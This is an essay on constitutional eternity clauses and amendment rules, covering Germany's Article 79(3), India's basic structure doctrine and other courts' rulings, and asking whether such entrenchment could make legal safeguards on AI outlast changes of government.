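# Eternity clauses and amendment difficulty as models for AI safeguards in constitutions

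## Constitutions, amendment rules and why they are considered for AI

A constitution is the supreme law of a country. It sets up the institutions of government, divides power among them and usually lists rights that the government must respect. Nearly every constitution contains an amendment rule, the procedure for changing its text. Most amendment rules make changing the constitution harder than passing an ordinary law, and lawyers call this difficulty entrenchment. Some constitutions also contain an eternity clause, or unamendable provision, which forbids certain amendments altogether. The best known is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law.

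Eternity clauses were once fairly rare. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that they appeared in 17% of new constitutions from 1789 to 1944, 27% from 1945 to 1988, and 53% from 1989 to 2013. More than 70 are in force, according to Böckenförde (2017) in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for constitution drafters from the intergovernmental body International IDEA. They protect very different things: presidential term limits in Honduras, national unity in Indonesia, and a long list in Portugal that includes the rights of workers' committees. Drafters often write such clauses after a dictatorship or a war, to stop the old abuses from returning or to secure a bargain that neither side fully trusts.

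An AI safeguard is a legal rule meant to keep AI systems, or those who build and use them, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Governments have so far written such rules mostly as statutes and executive orders, and some have already scrapped them. Hence the interest in constitutions. A safeguard with constitutional protection might outlast several changes of government. It might also sit in the text while everyone ignores it, or become so intolerable that the country throws out the constitution to be rid of it. (The "constitutions" that AI companies write for their models are a different thing: they are company documents about how a model should behave, and the company can rewrite them.)

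### The ladder of legal rules

One way to rank legal rules is by who has to agree before a rule goes away.

An executive order is a written directive from a president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that in the United States such an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president, acting alone, can generally revoke it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training runs, on how they protected the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary of Commerce set other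 criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than fifteen months old. The revocation took one line in a list of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Republican platform of 2024 had promised the repeal on the ground that the order stifled innovation, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. A follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) then required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had issued under Order 14110.

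On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some of its tasks similar to those in the order he had revoked. The new order provides for the government to examine advanced models for 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary. In under three years, American AI companies were given a duty to report, released from it, and then invited to submit their models for examination.

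A statute is sturdier because a legislature has to pass a new law to remove it, but legislatures often do. In 2024, Colorado enacted a law that placed obligations on AI developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. About two years later, on 14 May 2026, the state repealed it, replaced it with SB 26-189, and moved the compliance date to 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

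Legislatures sometimes try to protect a statute from their successors. New Zealand's Electoral Act requires three quarters of all members of parliament, or a majority in a referendum, to change certain electoral rules, including the voting age. But the section that sets this requirement does not cover itself, so a government with a bare majority could legally repeal it and then change the voting age. Anyone drafting an entrenched AI safeguard would need to entrench the rule that protects it as well.

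The next level is an ordinary constitutional provision, which legislators can change by following the amendment rule. This usually requires a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. The result can depend on whether that share is counted from the votes cast or from the whole membership. Böckenförde imagines a parliament of 100 in which 60 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The proposal passes if the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it requires two thirds of all members. The United States requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment by the usual route, and three quarters of the states to ratify it. Members of Congress have introduced more than 10,000 amendment measures, and the states have ratified 27 amendments. Even provisions this hard to change can be repealed. The Eighteenth Amendment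 of 1919 prohibited the making and selling of alcoholic drinks, and the Twenty-first repealed it in 1933.

Some constitutions use tiered amendment, in which a few provisions have a more demanding amendment procedure than the rest. In South Africa, a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly can amend most of the text, but amending the founding values in section 1, which include human dignity, the rule of law and regular elections, requires three quarters. Böckenförde offers the South African design as an alternative to eternity clauses because elected politicians keep the final say. The strictest tiers differ little from a total ban on amendment. In Mauritius, for example, extending parliament's term beyond five years requires a unanimous vote of parliament and then three quarters of the votes in a referendum.

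The eternity clause is the strictest amendment rule because it forbids certain changes entirely. Article 89 of the French constitution, for example, bars amendments to the republican form of government, so no majority, however large, can lawfully restore the monarchy by amendment. Someone must still enforce the ban, and in several countries, including India, Turkey and Brazil, courts may strike down an amendment because of its content even if it passed by the correct procedure. Scholars call this an unconstitutional constitutional amendment.

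An eternity clause can also be temporary. The US constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that kept Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves. That ban on amendment worked as a sunset clause, a provision that expires on a set date unless it is renewed. It is a precedent, though an unattractive one, for making an AI safeguard unamendable for twenty years and open to ordinary amendment afterwards.

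The ladder ranks procedures as written, but politics can change which are harder in practice. A two-thirds vote in parliament is hard to reach in the Netherlands, where proportional elections spread the seats over many parties, and much easier in Saint Lucia, where plurality voting fills a small parliament. Scholars therefore distinguish the formal procedure from amendment difficulty, which means how hard a constitution really is to amend. Some infer the difficulty from the procedure, while others infer it from the amendment rate, the number of amendments (or of years with an amendment) over a given period.

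### Amendment, replacement and informal change

Amendment changes a constitution by the procedure in its text, while replacement substitutes a new constitution. Some countries have rules for both. In Bulgaria, for example, parliament can pass most amendments itself, but a new constitution requires voters to elect a special assembly. Other constitutions contain no procedure for replacement, but countries have replaced them anyway.

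A constitution can change informally, with its text intact, when judges reinterpret a provision, officials stop enforcing it, or the practice around it shifts. The Dutch parliament, for example, reduced the king's role in forming governments by changing its own standing orders rather than the constitution. The US Supreme Court has changed what the constitution means in practice far more often than the states have ratified amendments, especially where the wording is vague. According to Böckenförde, the harder a constitution is to amend, the more likely judges generally are to make the adjustments.

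That pattern should concern anyone who wants to make an AI safeguard unamendable. Suppose a constitution required "human control" over AI systems in government. Someone would have to decide whether an official who approves a thousand automated decisions an hour is in control of them. If parliament could not amend the clause, those who wanted it relaxed would press the judges and agencies that apply it, who could interpret it more loosely without a vote.

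### Constituent power and the power to amend

An amendment can be unconstitutional, which is odd because its purpose is to change the constitution. The usual explanation goes back to Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and pamphleteer of the French Revolution. Sieyès distinguished constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, from constituted powers such as parliaments and courts, which a constitution creates. He held that constituent power belonged to the nation and that no earlier law could bind it.

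The power to amend fits neither category well. Whoever holds it can rewrite the powers of parliament and the courts, so it looks superior to both. Yet it exists only because the constitution provides for it, and it can be used only through the steps the constitution lays down. Roznai argues that the people, as makers of the constitution, have delegated a limited part of their authority to the bodies that amend it, and that those bodies cannot use this authority to destroy what they were given it to maintain. Roznai calls this a secondary constituent power.

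French deputies debated the same distinction in 1791. Their constitution recognized the nation's permanent right to change it but, in Roznai's account, banned amendments for ten years and then required approval by three successive legislatures and a special assembly. The deputy Antoine Barnave defended the arrangement, arguing that a text could limit the power to amend but could not control a total change, which belonged to the nation. An insurrection brought down the monarchy and the constitution in August 1792, before the ten years had passed.

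Scholars disagree about how far the limits on amendment reach. Under what the Turkish constitutional lawyer Kemal Gözler calls the formal theory, amenders must respect only the conditions in the text. Under the substantive theory, which Roznai associates above all with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, they also may not abolish the fundamental decisions that give a constitution its identity, even where the text contains no such ban. Roznai thinks the two theories can be combined, but Gözler thinks they are irreconcilable. The choice probably matters less for AI than it seems, because few judges would find that a rule on testing AI models belongs to the identity of a country's constitution. A drafter who wanted such a rule to be unamendable would have to say so in the text.

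The theory of delegation also limits what an eternity clause can do. Roznai's *Amendment Power, Constituent Power, and Popular Sovereignty* (2017) argues that unamendability restricts the power to amend a constitution but not the people's power to make a new one. An AI safeguard in an eternity clause would therefore have no legal claim to survive the replacement of the constitution. A practical difficulty is that "the people" seldom make a constitution directly. Assemblies, parties and sometimes generals do it in their name, and disputes over whether the people really authorized it tend to come afterwards.

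### The attraction and the danger

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 shows why people who want durable AI safeguards are drawn to putting them in constitutions. If the order's reporting duties had been in the US constitution, he would have needed the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress, where his party had only narrow majorities, and then of 38 states to remove them. In most countries, a supermajority rule forces a government to bargain with its opponents before it can remove a protected provision. A constitutional rule also binds the legislature and the government, as a safeguard against state misuse of AI would have to. The idea has reached practical politics in Greece, where there is a proposal to write AI into the constitution.

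The opposite worry is that a mistaken rule would be very hard to correct. Böckenförde warns that if an unamendable provision becomes untenable, nobody can repair it "without breaking the whole constitutional settlement". Detailed rules go out of date fastest. Apparently for this reason, Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to regularly update its technical conditions, which included a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An eternity clause would have fixed that threshold however much the technology changed, catching harmless models or missing dangerous ones.

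### Three tests of survival

Whether a protected rule has survived depends on the test used. The first test is whether the clause's text remains. Executive Order 14110 failed this test in January 2025, and Colorado's original act failed it in May 2026. Failures of this kind are easy to verify.

The second test is whether the clause still constrains conduct. This takes more work because reading the text isn't enough. It requires finding occasions when somebody powerful wanted to do what the clause forbids, and checking whether they held back, lost in court or went ahead anyway. If nobody has ever wanted to break a clause, it may have had no effect even though it has never been violated.

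The third test is whether the constitution containing the clause survives. The French constitution of 1791 failed this test within about a year, though its ban on amendments may not have been the cause. France was at war, and many revolutionaries wanted the king gone whatever the amendment rule. To blame an entrenched clause for a constitution's fall, we would want evidence that people tried to change the clause lawfully, found they could not, and replaced the constitution for that reason.

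## Germany's eternity clause and its record since 1949

West Germany adopted the Basic Law in May 1949 as a provisional constitution for a divided country. Amending it takes two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the Bundesrat, where the governments of the states vote. Article 79(3) forbids some amendments even with those majorities. In the English translation of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, these are amendments "affecting the division of the Federation into Länder" (the states), their participation in principle in legislation, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20".

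The eternity clause requires Germany to remain divided into states, though the map can change. Three states merged to form Baden-Württemberg in 1952 without breaching the clause. The states must also keep a real say in federal laws, but the clause does not guarantee the Bundesrat in its present form. The clause also protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights, and makes the basic rights that follow it binding on all three branches of government. Article 20 makes Germany a republic, a democracy, a federation, a state under the rule of law and a "social state", which has to look after people in need.

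The clause covers Articles 1 and 20, but beginners in law often misread it as covering Articles 1 *to* 20, according to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law* (2024), the text of a lecture. Articles 2 to 19 contain most of the familiar rights, including free speech, property and the inviolability of the home. A two-thirds majority can restrict these rights, but not so far that it violates human dignity, because that part of each right also belongs to Article 1. Even in Articles 1 and 20, the clause protects the principles, not the wording. Parliament could reword Article 20, or hold elections every five years instead of every four, and Germany would still be a democracy.

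### The Weimar experience

The clause was a response to the end of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. The republic's 1919 constitution allowed two thirds of the Reichstag, the parliament, to change anything in it. On 23 March 1933 Hitler's government used this procedure to pass the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, and they could tell judges and civil servants that the new order had come about legally.

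The drafters of 1949 wanted to deny any successor that excuse. According to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern lecture, they knew that an article could not stop a revolution or a broad anti-democratic majority. They wanted to force anyone who overthrew the democratic order to do so openly, without claiming legitimacy under the Basic Law.

The popular account, in which a defenseless democracy lawfully voted itself out of existence, is open to dispute on both points. The same lecture points out that several German states banned the Nazi party in 1922 and that a nationwide ban followed its failed putsch in Munich in 1923, though the authorities enforced such bans so unevenly that a party banned in Prussia could move its activities to Bavaria. The lawfulness of the vote on the Enabling Act is questionable because the government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding beforehand,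 and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. The president had already suspended basic rights by emergency decree after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, which required no amendment. If this is right, an eternity clause in the 1919 constitution would have changed the legal form of Hitler's takeover more than its outcome.

### The wiretapping case of 1970

The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which has two panels, called senates, of eight judges each, enforces Article 79(3). The court referred to the clause as early as 1951, but the first major challenge to an amendment came from a dispute over wiretapping.

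In 1968 the Bundestag and Bundesrat amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of mail and telephone calls. The amendment allowed a statute to let officials monitor people without ever telling them, if the monitoring was meant to protect national security or the democratic order. People who never learned of the monitoring could hardly challenge it in court. The statute could also replace court review of such monitoring with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The states of Hesse and Bremen argued that the amendment infringed Articles 1 and 20, according to Quimbee's *Privacy of Communications Case [The Klass Case]*, a summary for law students.

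The court upheld the amendment on 15 December 1970. According to Scholtes (2025), in *Freeing Constitutional Identity from Unamendability*, the court's test allows an amendment to modify a protected principle internally but not to fundamentally abandon it. The majority read the clause narrowly because they took its purpose to be preventing authoritarian or totalitarian rule from arriving under a veneer of legality, and replacing one form of review with another fell far short of that.

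The majority, however, interpreted the amendment in light of the rest of the constitution and concluded that officials must inform people that they were monitored once doing so no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance. The court therefore voided a provision of the surveillance statute that ruled this out, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Klass and Others v. Germany*.

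Three of the eight judges would have voided the amendment itself. In their *Dissenting Opinion on the Judgment of 15 December 1970*, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) argued that the amendment plainly allowed surveillance without notice, and that the court had to decide whether that text was valid. They objected that the majority had instead softened the text by interpretation and then approved the softened version.

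This objection matters for anyone who hopes to rely on an eternity clause. A court that can reinterpret an amendment until it is harmless will rarely need to strike one down, so the harsher wording stays in the constitution, where later judges may read it less generously.

### Microphones in the home

The argument came up again in 2004. In March 1998, after years of public controversy over what Germans called the "major eavesdropping", parliament had amended Article 13 to let police bug private homes in criminal investigations. Under the new text, police needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime, and other methods had to be futile or disproportionately difficult. Three judges normally had to issue the warrant, which was limited in time.

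The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) addressed whether this amendment violated human dignity. The court held that dignity includes a core of private life, such as the expression of feelings, intimate reflections and sexuality, which the state may not enter for any reason. In most constitutional cases, judges weigh a right against the public interest, but they may not do so with this core, however serious the crime. Conversations about crimes already committed fall outside the core, even in a bedroom.

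The majority upheld the amendment by reading it to authorize only statutes that respected the core, although its text did not mention one. The court found that several provisions of the statute violated the Basic Law and gave parliament until 30 June 2005 to fix them. Police would have to stop listening when a conversation entered the core, delete the recordings and make no use of them.

Justices Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt agreed with the majority about the statute but would have struck down the amendment too. They argued that nobody can tell whether a conversation behind closed doors is intimate without listening to it, so the amendment made some intrusion into the core unavoidable. They also insisted that judges take amendments literally, because otherwise Article 79(3) cannot prevent the gradual erosion of the constitution. They wrote that by 2004 the task was "to resist a bitter ending"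 to a process that the clause was supposed to resist at its beginning.

Neither side clearly won these two cases. The amendments stand, but the surveillance they allow is narrower than parliament had provided for. The clause seems to have worked more as a reason for judges to write safeguards into the law than as a veto.

### The Lisbon judgment

The 2009 case concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganized the European Union and gave it more powers. Members of the Bundestag and others challenged the German act approving the treaty, an accompanying amendment to the Basic Law, and a statute on parliament's role in EU affairs. They argued that Germany was handing over so much authority that voting for the Bundestag would lose its meaning.

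In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court tested the Treaty of Lisbon against what it called Germany's constitutional identity, whose inviolable core it found in Article 79(3). Parliament may transfer powers to the EU, but it must keep enough of them for Germans to shape their own political and social conditions. It may not let the EU decide how far the EU's own powers extend. It also may not take Germany into a European federal state, because that requires a direct decision by the German people.

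The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Lisbon Treaty and the related amendment to the Basic Law. But it held that the accompanying statute gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too little say, and barred the government from completing ratification until new legislation was in force. Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, complained that the court's argument was strikingly at odds with the result, since it had approved the treaty by a convoluted route.

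Since then the clause has mostly served a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. Behre (2021), in *A European Ministry of Finance*, observes that the court now uses it mainly to guard against European integration that goes too far. The judges also enlarged the clause in the Lisbon judgment by naming policy areas especially close to national democracy, among them criminal law, taxation, welfare and the military. Scholtes sees little logic in the list. Parliament loses power over whatever the court places under the clause, and judges decide what the protected principles require, so whether this would benefit an AI safeguard depends on who the judges are.

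Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), the eternity clause. A Katholische Akademie in Bayern lecture confirmed this for the Basic Law's first 75 years, during which parliament amended the text dozens of times.

### Can Germans get around the clause?

Under Article 146, its last article, the Basic Law will cease to apply on the day that a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. In 1949 this expressed the hope of reunification. When reunification came in 1990, the eastern states joined under the existing constitution, and parliament reworded Article 146 but kept it. The article does not specify who would draft a new constitution or how the people would adopt it.

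German lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) limits the adoption of a new constitution under Article 146. Some argue that it cannot, because it addresses those who amend the constitution, while Article 146 recognizes the constituent power of the people. Behre cites scholars who hold that only this power can overcome the clause, which fits Roznai's theory of delegation. Others reply that the present Article 146 is itself the product of an amendment, and that amenders could not authorize what Article 79(3) forbade them to do. A further argument is that dignity, freedom and equality are universal and bind even a people making a new constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court mentioned this possibility in the Lisbon judgment and expressly left it open.

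The question has so far had no practical importance. Calls for a fundamental overhaul remain isolated, according to *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update* (2026), an article on deutschland.de. If a majority ever wanted a new constitution without the protected principles, a ruling on the scope of Article 79(3) would probably not settle the matter.

German constitutional lawyers generally hold that parliament cannot escape Article 79(3) by repealing it, because a ban that its addressees could lift would not bind them. The article does not list itself among the things it protects, so on a literal reading two thirds of both chambers could delete it and then abolish the federation. New Zealand's entrenched electoral rules have the same gap. The Federal Constitutional Court has not had to rule on a repeal, but its Lisbon judgment supports the lawyers' conclusion. The court reasoned that the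 people gave no state body a mandate to dispose of the constitution's identity, and parliament would be trying to grant itself that mandate if it deleted the clause.

### What the record can show

Article 79(3) has done very well on two of the three tests of survival, since both its text and the constitution around it remain. The third test, whether it constrains conduct, is harder to judge because no government subject to it has had both the votes and the will to end the democratic order.

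In an interview with Kipp (2025) in *A Fragile Constitution*, Dieter Grimm, a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court from 1987 to 1999, said that the eternity clause and most of the other precautions against a second Weimar had never been needed to prevent a change of system. The Federal Republic had come through deep political conflicts and years of terrorism, but its constitutional order met no serious threat in its first 75 years. Parties that rejected that order came and went without entering parliament.

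That has changed, in Grimm's view. The Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party whose commitment to the Basic Law Grimm considers doubtful, came second in the February 2025 election with about 20% of the vote. It is far from a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, but it might not need one. Germany selects constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, which has kept any one side from dominating the court, but only an ordinary statute requires this. Shortly before the election, parliament wrote other protections for the court into the Basic Law but left this one out. A party with a simple majority could therefore lower the threshold and appoint loyal judges, and Grimm warned that the new protections would then be ineffective.

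The eternity clause has the same weakness. Nobody would have to amend Article 1 if a friendly court found that a new law left human dignity intact. Grimm similarly thought that the actual risk to the EU's values was reinterpretation, not open rejection.

The German record is good evidence about how an eternity clause works under moderate pressure, but poor evidence about extreme pressure. The moderate pressure came from governments that accepted democracy but wanted more surveillance or more European integration than the clause comfortably allowed. They got most of what they wanted, subject to conditions, which they obeyed. A democracy with strong parties and a respected court might have lasted just as long without Article 79(3), and one country's history is not enough to separate the clause's effect from theirs.

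### Which AI rules follow from human dignity?

Germany's eternity clause contains no AI safeguard, but it would protect a rule that judges derived from human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court's rulings can be used to work out what such a rule could be. The court asks whether the state is treating someone as a mere object, in a way that calls into question their status as a conscious subject. *Menschenwürde* (Gärditz, 2019), a set of lecture notes from the University of Bonn, likewise describes the protection of dignity as directed against degrading violations of the individual. An advocate of an AI safeguard therefore has to point to a person whom the state degrades or fails to protect from degradation.

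A limit on AI surveillance is the easiest safeguard to fit under the eternity clause. Suppose the police placed microphones throughout a suspect's apartment and had a language model transcribe everything, passing on only the talk of crimes. The 2004 ruling restricts collecting intimate conversations as well as using them, and a model has to process a conversation before it can classify it, so the police would have a weak defense in saying that no officer heard the intimate parts. Even a two-thirds majority could not authorize the state to monitor the core of private life, whether with software or human listeners.

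A ban on purely automated punishment is plausible too. A court that sent someone to prison on the strength of a risk score, without any person hearing them, would come close to treating them as an object. The same argument would not cover all automated decisions, since getting a tax bill from a computer is hardly degrading.

Dignity can also require the state to provide for people. In 2010 the court derived a right to a minimum subsistence from dignity and the social state principle together, according to the Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte's *Meilensteine 70 Jahre Grundgesetz*. The right covers physical existence and a minimum of social, cultural and political participation. If AI put millions of people out of work, the state would not have to give them jobs, but it would still owe each of them this minimum.

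The most interesting candidate is a ban on handing government over to machines. In the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court based the right to take part in public authority on human dignity. It held that citizens may not be subject to "an inescapable political power which they are fundamentally incapable of freely determining". The judges had the EU in mind, but the phrase would also fit an AI system that made binding political decisions and that voters could not remove. It would be much harder to challenge ministers who only took advice from an AI system, even if they always followed it.

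Dignity does not entail most of the usual AI safety rules, such as a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a security standard for model weights, or a duty to test models before release. These rules reduce risks to the whole population, mostly from private companies, and reasonable legislatures could choose quite different ones. The best counterargument is that Article 1 obliges the state to protect dignity as well as to respect it. If an AI system threatened to kill or subjugate large numbers of people, a government that did nothing would arguably breach that duty. But parliament would still decide how to protect people, so it could repeal almost any particular AI statute as long as it did not leave them defenseless.

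Parliament could try to close this gap by adding an AI safeguard to Article 1 or Article 20, but that probably would not make the safeguard eternal. The prevailing view among German commentators is that Article 79(3) protects the principles its makers laid down in 1949, not later additions, because amenders lack the authority to bind their successors. On this view, Parliament could later remove the safeguard by the same two-thirds vote of both chambers needed to add it.

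## When courts strike down constitutional amendments

Germany's constitutional court has reviewed amendments for over half a century without striking one down. Courts in other countries have struck them down, sometimes under an eternity clause and sometimes under limits that judges inferred from the constitution as a whole. The difference matters for AI safeguards because drafters can write an eternity clause to protect anything they like, while judges infer limits only to protect what they consider fundamental.

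Roznai (2017), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, explains why it looks contradictory for a court to strike down a correctly passed amendment for its content. A statute can be unconstitutional because it ranks below the constitution, but an amendment is part of the constitution. When two rules of equal rank conflict, lawyers normally apply the later one, which here is the amendment.

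### Written limits and inferred limits

Turkey's constitution declares the republic secular and forbids amending that declaration. In February 2008, 411 of the 550 members of parliament voted to amend two other articles, on equality and education, so that women could wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court annulled the amendment that June by nine votes to two, ruling that it undermined secularism. The constitution allowed the court to review amendments only for their form, but the judges reasoned that respecting the eternity clause was a formal requirement.

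The ruling had little lasting effect on what students wore. From 2010 the national Higher Education Council pressed universities to stop enforcing the headscarf ban, and most did, without an amendment and with the protected text still in place.

A written limit can also be so vague that judges have to supply most of its content. The Czech constitution forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. In 2009 the Czech parliament passed a one-off constitutional act to end its lower house's term early. The Constitutional Court voided it because parliament had suspended the general rules for a single case. Early elections are hardly an attack on democracy, so few readers would have guessed that the clause covered them.

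### India's basic structure doctrine

The best-known limits that courts have inferred come from India, whose 1950 constitution contains no eternity clause. Under Article 368, Parliament can amend most provisions if two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members in each house approve. For some provisions, half the state legislatures must also ratify.

The conflict began when governments wanted to break up large estates, the owners invoked their right to property, and Parliament amended the constitution to defeat their claims. The Supreme Court upheld such amendments in 1951 and 1965. In 1967, in *Golak Nath v. State of Punjab*, it reversed its position by six votes to five and held that Parliament could not take away fundamental rights even by amendment.

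Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in 1971 and used it to reverse the ruling. The Twenty-fourth Amendment declared that Parliament could amend any provision. The Twenty-fifth shielded certain economic laws from challenges based on rights and stopped courts from asking whether a law served the economic goals Parliament had declared for it.

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala that stood to lose land, challenged these amendments before thirteen judges, the largest bench in the court's history. On 24 April 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, they ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". The court upheld most of the changes Parliament had made but struck down the part that barred judicial review.

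Justice H. R. Khanna, whose opinion decided the case, reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it while the old one survives. According to Roznai, Khanna quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had argued that a body set up under a constitution cannot change the pillars that support its own authority. The judges in the majority listed different pillars. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri, for example, named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism.

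The government retaliated within two days by passing over three senior judges who had sided with the majority and appointing A. N. Ray, a dissenter, as chief justice. In June 1975 a lower court voided Gandhi's election to Parliament for campaign violations, and her government declared a state of emergency. Parliament then amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in November 1975 but upheld her election on other grounds.

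Parliament responded in 1976 with the Forty-second Amendment, which added two clauses to Article 368. One barred courts from questioning any amendment on any ground, and the other declared that Parliament's power to amend had no limits. The owners of a nationalized textile mill challenged both clauses, and in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980) five judges unanimously struck them down. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud held that the limit on the amending power was itself part of the basic structure, so Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

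After *Minerva Mills*, Parliament had no legal way to overrule the doctrine, since any amendment that tried to would violate it. Only the court can abandon it. Politics also mattered. The emergency had made unlimited parliamentary power look much less attractive, and voters had removed Gandhi in 1977. The court might not have dared to go as far in 1976.

The doctrine is hardest to defend in a case about judicial appointments. Under a system that the Supreme Court had created in a 1993 judgment, senior judges effectively chose new judges. In 2014 Parliament amended the constitution to replace this system with a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent outsiders, in which any two members could block an appointment. Nobody in either house voted against the amendment, and the required number of states ratified it. On 16 October 2015 the court struck it down by four votes to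 one, holding that it endangered judicial independence, and restored the earlier system. The danger may have been real, as the law minister and one outsider could have vetoed any candidate. But the judges were ruling on their own profession's control over appointments, and the limit they applied to Parliament was one that judges had created.

### Colombia, Israel and Kenya

Colombia's 1991 constitution has no eternity clause, and it limits the Constitutional Court to reviewing amendments for procedural defects. In 2003 the court got around this limit by reasoning that whether Congress has the power to make a change at all is a procedural question, and that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to replace it.

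In 2005 the judges used this test to allow President Álvaro Uribe a second consecutive term. On 26 February 2010 they refused a third, voting seven to two to strike down the law that called a referendum on it. Their reasons included procedural failures, such as the campaign greatly exceeding its spending limit and Congress altering the question after citizens signed the petition. But the court also held that twelve years under one president would upset the balance of powers, because Uribe would appoint or influence the members of bodies meant to check him. Uribe was very popular and might well have won, yet he accepted the ruling and left office that August.

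Israel has no single written constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, has passed a series of Basic Laws that serve as one, and it can change most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended a Basic Law to stop courts from overturning decisions of the government and its ministers as unreasonable. The amendment passed by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court, sitting with all fifteen justices, struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the justices held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases.

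Two of the eight justices in the majority, Esther Hayut and Anat Baron, had already retired and took part only because Israeli law gives departing justices three months to finish pending cases. Without them, the amendment would have stood by seven votes to six. An AI safeguard that relied on judges to infer a limit could also depend on chance details such as retirement dates.

Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the Indian basic structure doctrine by six votes to one on 31 March 2022. The case concerned a package of amendments, backed by President Uhuru Kenyatta, that would have created the post of prime minister and seventy new constituencies. The High Court and the Court of Appeal had both adopted the doctrine and held that changing the basic structure required civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. The Supreme Court judges saw no gap for courts to fill,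 because the constitution of 2010 already uses tiered amendment and requires a referendum for changes to ten listed matters, including the bill of rights, the president's term and the independence of the judiciary.

The package still failed, because the court held that the president could not start an amendment by popular initiative, a route the constitution reserves for citizens. The court thus stopped a sitting president by enforcing a written procedure, without relying on any theory of the constitution's identity.

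### Roznai's theory of delegated power

Roznai argues that the paradox disappears because the people only delegated the power to amend. Roznai compares the people to someone who sets up a trust, and the amending body to a trustee. A trustee may control a great deal of property but must follow the terms of the trust and serve its purpose.

If the amending power is held in trust, explicit limits on it follow fairly easily. An eternity clause is one of the terms of the trust, so the trustee must obey it even if it protects something trivial. The clause prevails over a later, conflicting amendment because its makers had the higher authority, just as a constitution prevails over a later statute.

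Roznai derives three implied limits on the power to amend a constitution. An amending body may not destroy the constitution, because its authority comes from the constitution. It may not remove the constitution's basic principles, because that amounts to replacing the constitution. It must also act in good faith, so it may not use an amendment to do the ordinary work of a legislature or a court, such as punishing a named person.

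Critics call the step from delegation to implied limits a non sequitur, because a body could owe its power to the constitution, follow the procedure exactly, and still have permission to replace everything. Roznai replies that an agent never has all the authority of the principal, and that even unrestricted permission to amend a constitution is permission to amend it, not to replace it. This seems right about most kinds of agency, but it assumes that founders meant to delegate only limited power. Where they wrote an amendment rule without exceptions, they may have meant that anything could change.

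Written limits on amendment have become common independently of the theory. Roznai's count of new constitutions shows a steady rise in such clauses. This is evidence of what drafters wanted, but not that the clauses worked or that countries without them have accepted implied limits.

### Judicial power and democratic cost

Critics complain that judges who strike down amendments appoint themselves guardians of a constitution's identity and then decide what that identity is. Gözler objects that constitutional provisions do not derive their validity from one another, so none ranks above another, however important it may be morally. Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment, worries that ranking provisions weakens the authority of the text as a whole. Roznai answers that judges should ask which principles make the whole document coherent, rather than pick out favorite provisions.

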